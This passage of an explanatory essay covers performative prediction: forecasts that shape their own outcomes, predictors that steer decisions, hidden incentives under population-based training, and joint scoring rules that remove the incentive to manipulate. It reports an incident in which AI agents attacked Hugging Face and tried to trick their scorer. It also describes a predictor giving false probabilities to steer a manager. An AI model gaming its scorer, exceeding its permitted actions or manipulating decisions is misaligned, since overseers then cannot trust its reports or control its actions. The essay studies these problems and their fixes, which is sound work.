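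Changing how the diners respond can distinguish the two programs, much as changing the ice distinguished two kinds of mouse. If a higher forecast made the number of diners vary more, with a variance of t instead of 30 − t, retraining would still lead to 20, but the program that accounts for its own effect would pick 18.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of settings, retraining settles on a forecast of 75 percent heads, and the coin then comes up heads 75 percent of the time. The forecast with the smallest average error is about 83 percent, although the coin then comes up heads only about 77 percent of the time. The higher forecast has a smaller error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises the same concern about AI systems that answer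 questions, since changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer.

### When the gap matters

How much stable and optimal forecasts differ depends on the population and the measure of error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every stable forecast is close to every optimal one if people respond only weakly to forecasts. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, emphasize that a stable forecast can also be far from optimal, and develop methods for minimizing the performative risk directly. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the optimal forecast's performative risk is never higher than a stable one's, but the optimal forecast may still be worse for the people concerned.

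*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Retraining the predictor never produces a stable forecast for these patients, because a prediction of 90 percent leads to extra care, so the next prediction is 20 percent, which leads to no extra care and a prediction of 90 percent again.

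Now suppose the program minimizes its error and takes its own effect into account. It predicts 70 percent, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care, and 90 percent of these patients die. Its average squared error is 0.13, whereas any prediction that triggered the care would have an error above 0.41. The hospital wanted accurate predictions to save lives, but the prediction with the lowest error is one that results in the most deaths.

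### A predictor that looks ahead

Ordinary retraining leads to 20, so someone worried about predictors has to explain how a predictor could come to pick 22. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way in *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*. In self-supervised learning, programmers hide parts of a file and train a system to predict them. Language models learn this way by predicting the next word. Normally the programmers choose the files beforehand, so the predictions can't affect the files.

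Byrnes imagines engineers who ask such a system to name a promising material for solar cells. They then train it further on journal articles about the material it names, so its answer determines its later training data. He also supposes that the system considers how the text might continue and chooses the most coherent continuation. If articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and articles about hematite are clear, the system may answer "hematite" because clear articles will follow.

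Suppose, for example, that the system gives pyrite a probability of 60 percent and hematite 40 percent. Articles about pyrite are hard to predict, so the system divides the 60 percent equally among 1,000 possible continuations, but it divides the 40 percent for hematite equally among only 10. Each pyrite continuation then has a probability of 0.6/1,000, or 0.0006, and each hematite continuation has a probability of 0.4/10, or 0.04. A system that looks for the single most probable continuation will answer "hematite", even though it gives pyrite the higher total probability.

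A reader objected that this reasoning is mistaken. The probabilities of the 1,000 continuations with pyrite still add up to 60 percent, so a system that samples its answers from consistent probabilities will output "pyrite" 60 percent of the time. The reader added that language models already represent such probabilities. Byrnes accepted the logic but expected practical systems to use shortcuts that sometimes break it, as people's reasoning does.

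The same reader had a more general objection, based on how gradient descent works. If a system predicts that the European Union will pass laws about potatoes, and the text mentions corn instead, training makes "corn" more likely next time. It doesn't reward the system for having made later text easier to predict. Repeated training may lead to predictions that confirm themselves, but it doesn't search among them for the ones with the smallest error. In the restaurant example, this means training leads to 20, not 22.

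Byrnes replied that his argument doesn't require training to reward easy data. Training may reward a general habit of looking for anything relevant to the upcoming text, which could include the effects of the system's own output. Suppose the system considers answer X likely and text Y unlikely, and then learns that X causes Y. It should raise its estimate of Y, but it might lower its estimate of X instead, and its choice of answer would then depend on what the answer causes.

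This mechanism is possible, but Byrnes offered it as brainstorming and asked his readers to test it on language models. An occasional error of this kind would not make a system good at steering. The system might avoid pyrite because of the articles that would follow, but the error would not make it adjust if the engineers started sending different articles. It would adjust only if its training favoured answers with useful consequences.

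### Selecting among learners

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, told Skalse in a comment that training could turn an optimizer_1 into an optimizer_2 from the outside. Another reader thought the change might go unnoticed until someone took the system out of its simulated training environment.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a simpler version of Hubinger's idea. They asked whether changing the training method could make a program exploit its effect on its own data, even if the score stayed the same. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the program's performance, and hidden if the program would not learn that behaviour however long it trained. In the restaurant example, the incentive to forecast 22 diners is present, but it is hidden from a program that only retrains.

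The change they tested was population-based training, in which many programs learn side by side. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly alters the settings that control how each one learns. Like Layzell's genetic algorithm, it keeps whatever scores well, so it can also reward a program for the results of its earlier outputs.

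In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged 0. Predicting 0 for each therefore gave the lowest expected error within a single round. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other stopped varying in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round, while always predicting 0.51 for the first number and 0 for the other gives about 1.26.

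The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can cooperate or defect. Here each program played against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round. But a program that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the programs to consider only the current reward, so a program passed the test if it defected.

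The programs that learned by gradient methods almost always passed both tests without population-based training but often failed with it, especially in large populations and when the procedure replaced programs frequently. The selection procedure compared programs after their earlier actions had affected their results, and copied the ones that had benefited. Krueger and colleagues had not changed the score or told any program to consider the future.

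This explanation doesn't cover every failure. Some programs cooperated even when the procedure selected among them after every round, before cooperation could bring any later reward. The researchers suspected that a program that was cooperating now had probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so got a higher reward. They found support for this in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Even without population-based training, a Q-learning program that considered only immediate rewards cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received 0 when it cooperated and −0.5 when it defected. The program was crediting its current move with a reward that came from the previous one, although from its behaviour alone it seems to be giving up immediate reward for later reward.

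To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved the programs between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one program's action went to another. Failures fell almost to the normal level in both tests, although with ten programs and selection after every round, the programs still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

They then simulated a news recommendation service. In the simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who weren't interested in what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra changes appeared only in programs that were more than 60 percent accurate. Moving the programs between copies of the environment didn't work well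 in this simulation.

These results are good evidence that a training method can introduce steering that isn't explicitly part of the score. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because the programs were tiny and the researchers deliberately built an opportunity for steering into every environment. In the news simulation, recommendations changed the users under both training methods, so the experiment could only show that one method changed them more.

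*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a far larger incident in 2026, in which AI agents at OpenAI coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had tools from the start, so the incident is not a case of a pure solver turning into an optimizer_2. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their findings reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their work.

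### Making the effect worthless

Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to take its own effect into account. It might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or people might select predictors by their results, as happens in population-based training and could happen through competition between companies. A predictor trained only on historical data might also start to influence outcomes once people use it.

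Asking a predictor what would happen under each possible decision keeps its answers from depending on how people react to them, but it can still influence which decision they make. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, a manager wants a particular outcome, which has a 50 percent chance under plan A and a 25 percent chance under plan B. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens under the chosen plan. If it reports the true probabilities, the manager picks A and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it instead reports a 20 percent chance under A, the manager picks B and never tests the false claim about A. The expected score rises to −0.56 because the result of B is more predictable.

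Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and subtract each one's score from the other's. A more predictable plan then helps both equally, so neither gains by influencing the choice. He first assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities, and proves that the manager can then find the best plan. In a small simulated environment, training with this score made predictions more accurate and led to better decisions. It also removed manipulation that the models had already learned, faster than taking away the incentive to manipulate did. The predictions still affect the world, because the manager acts on them, but the score no longer rewards predictors for steering the manager towards a particular plan.
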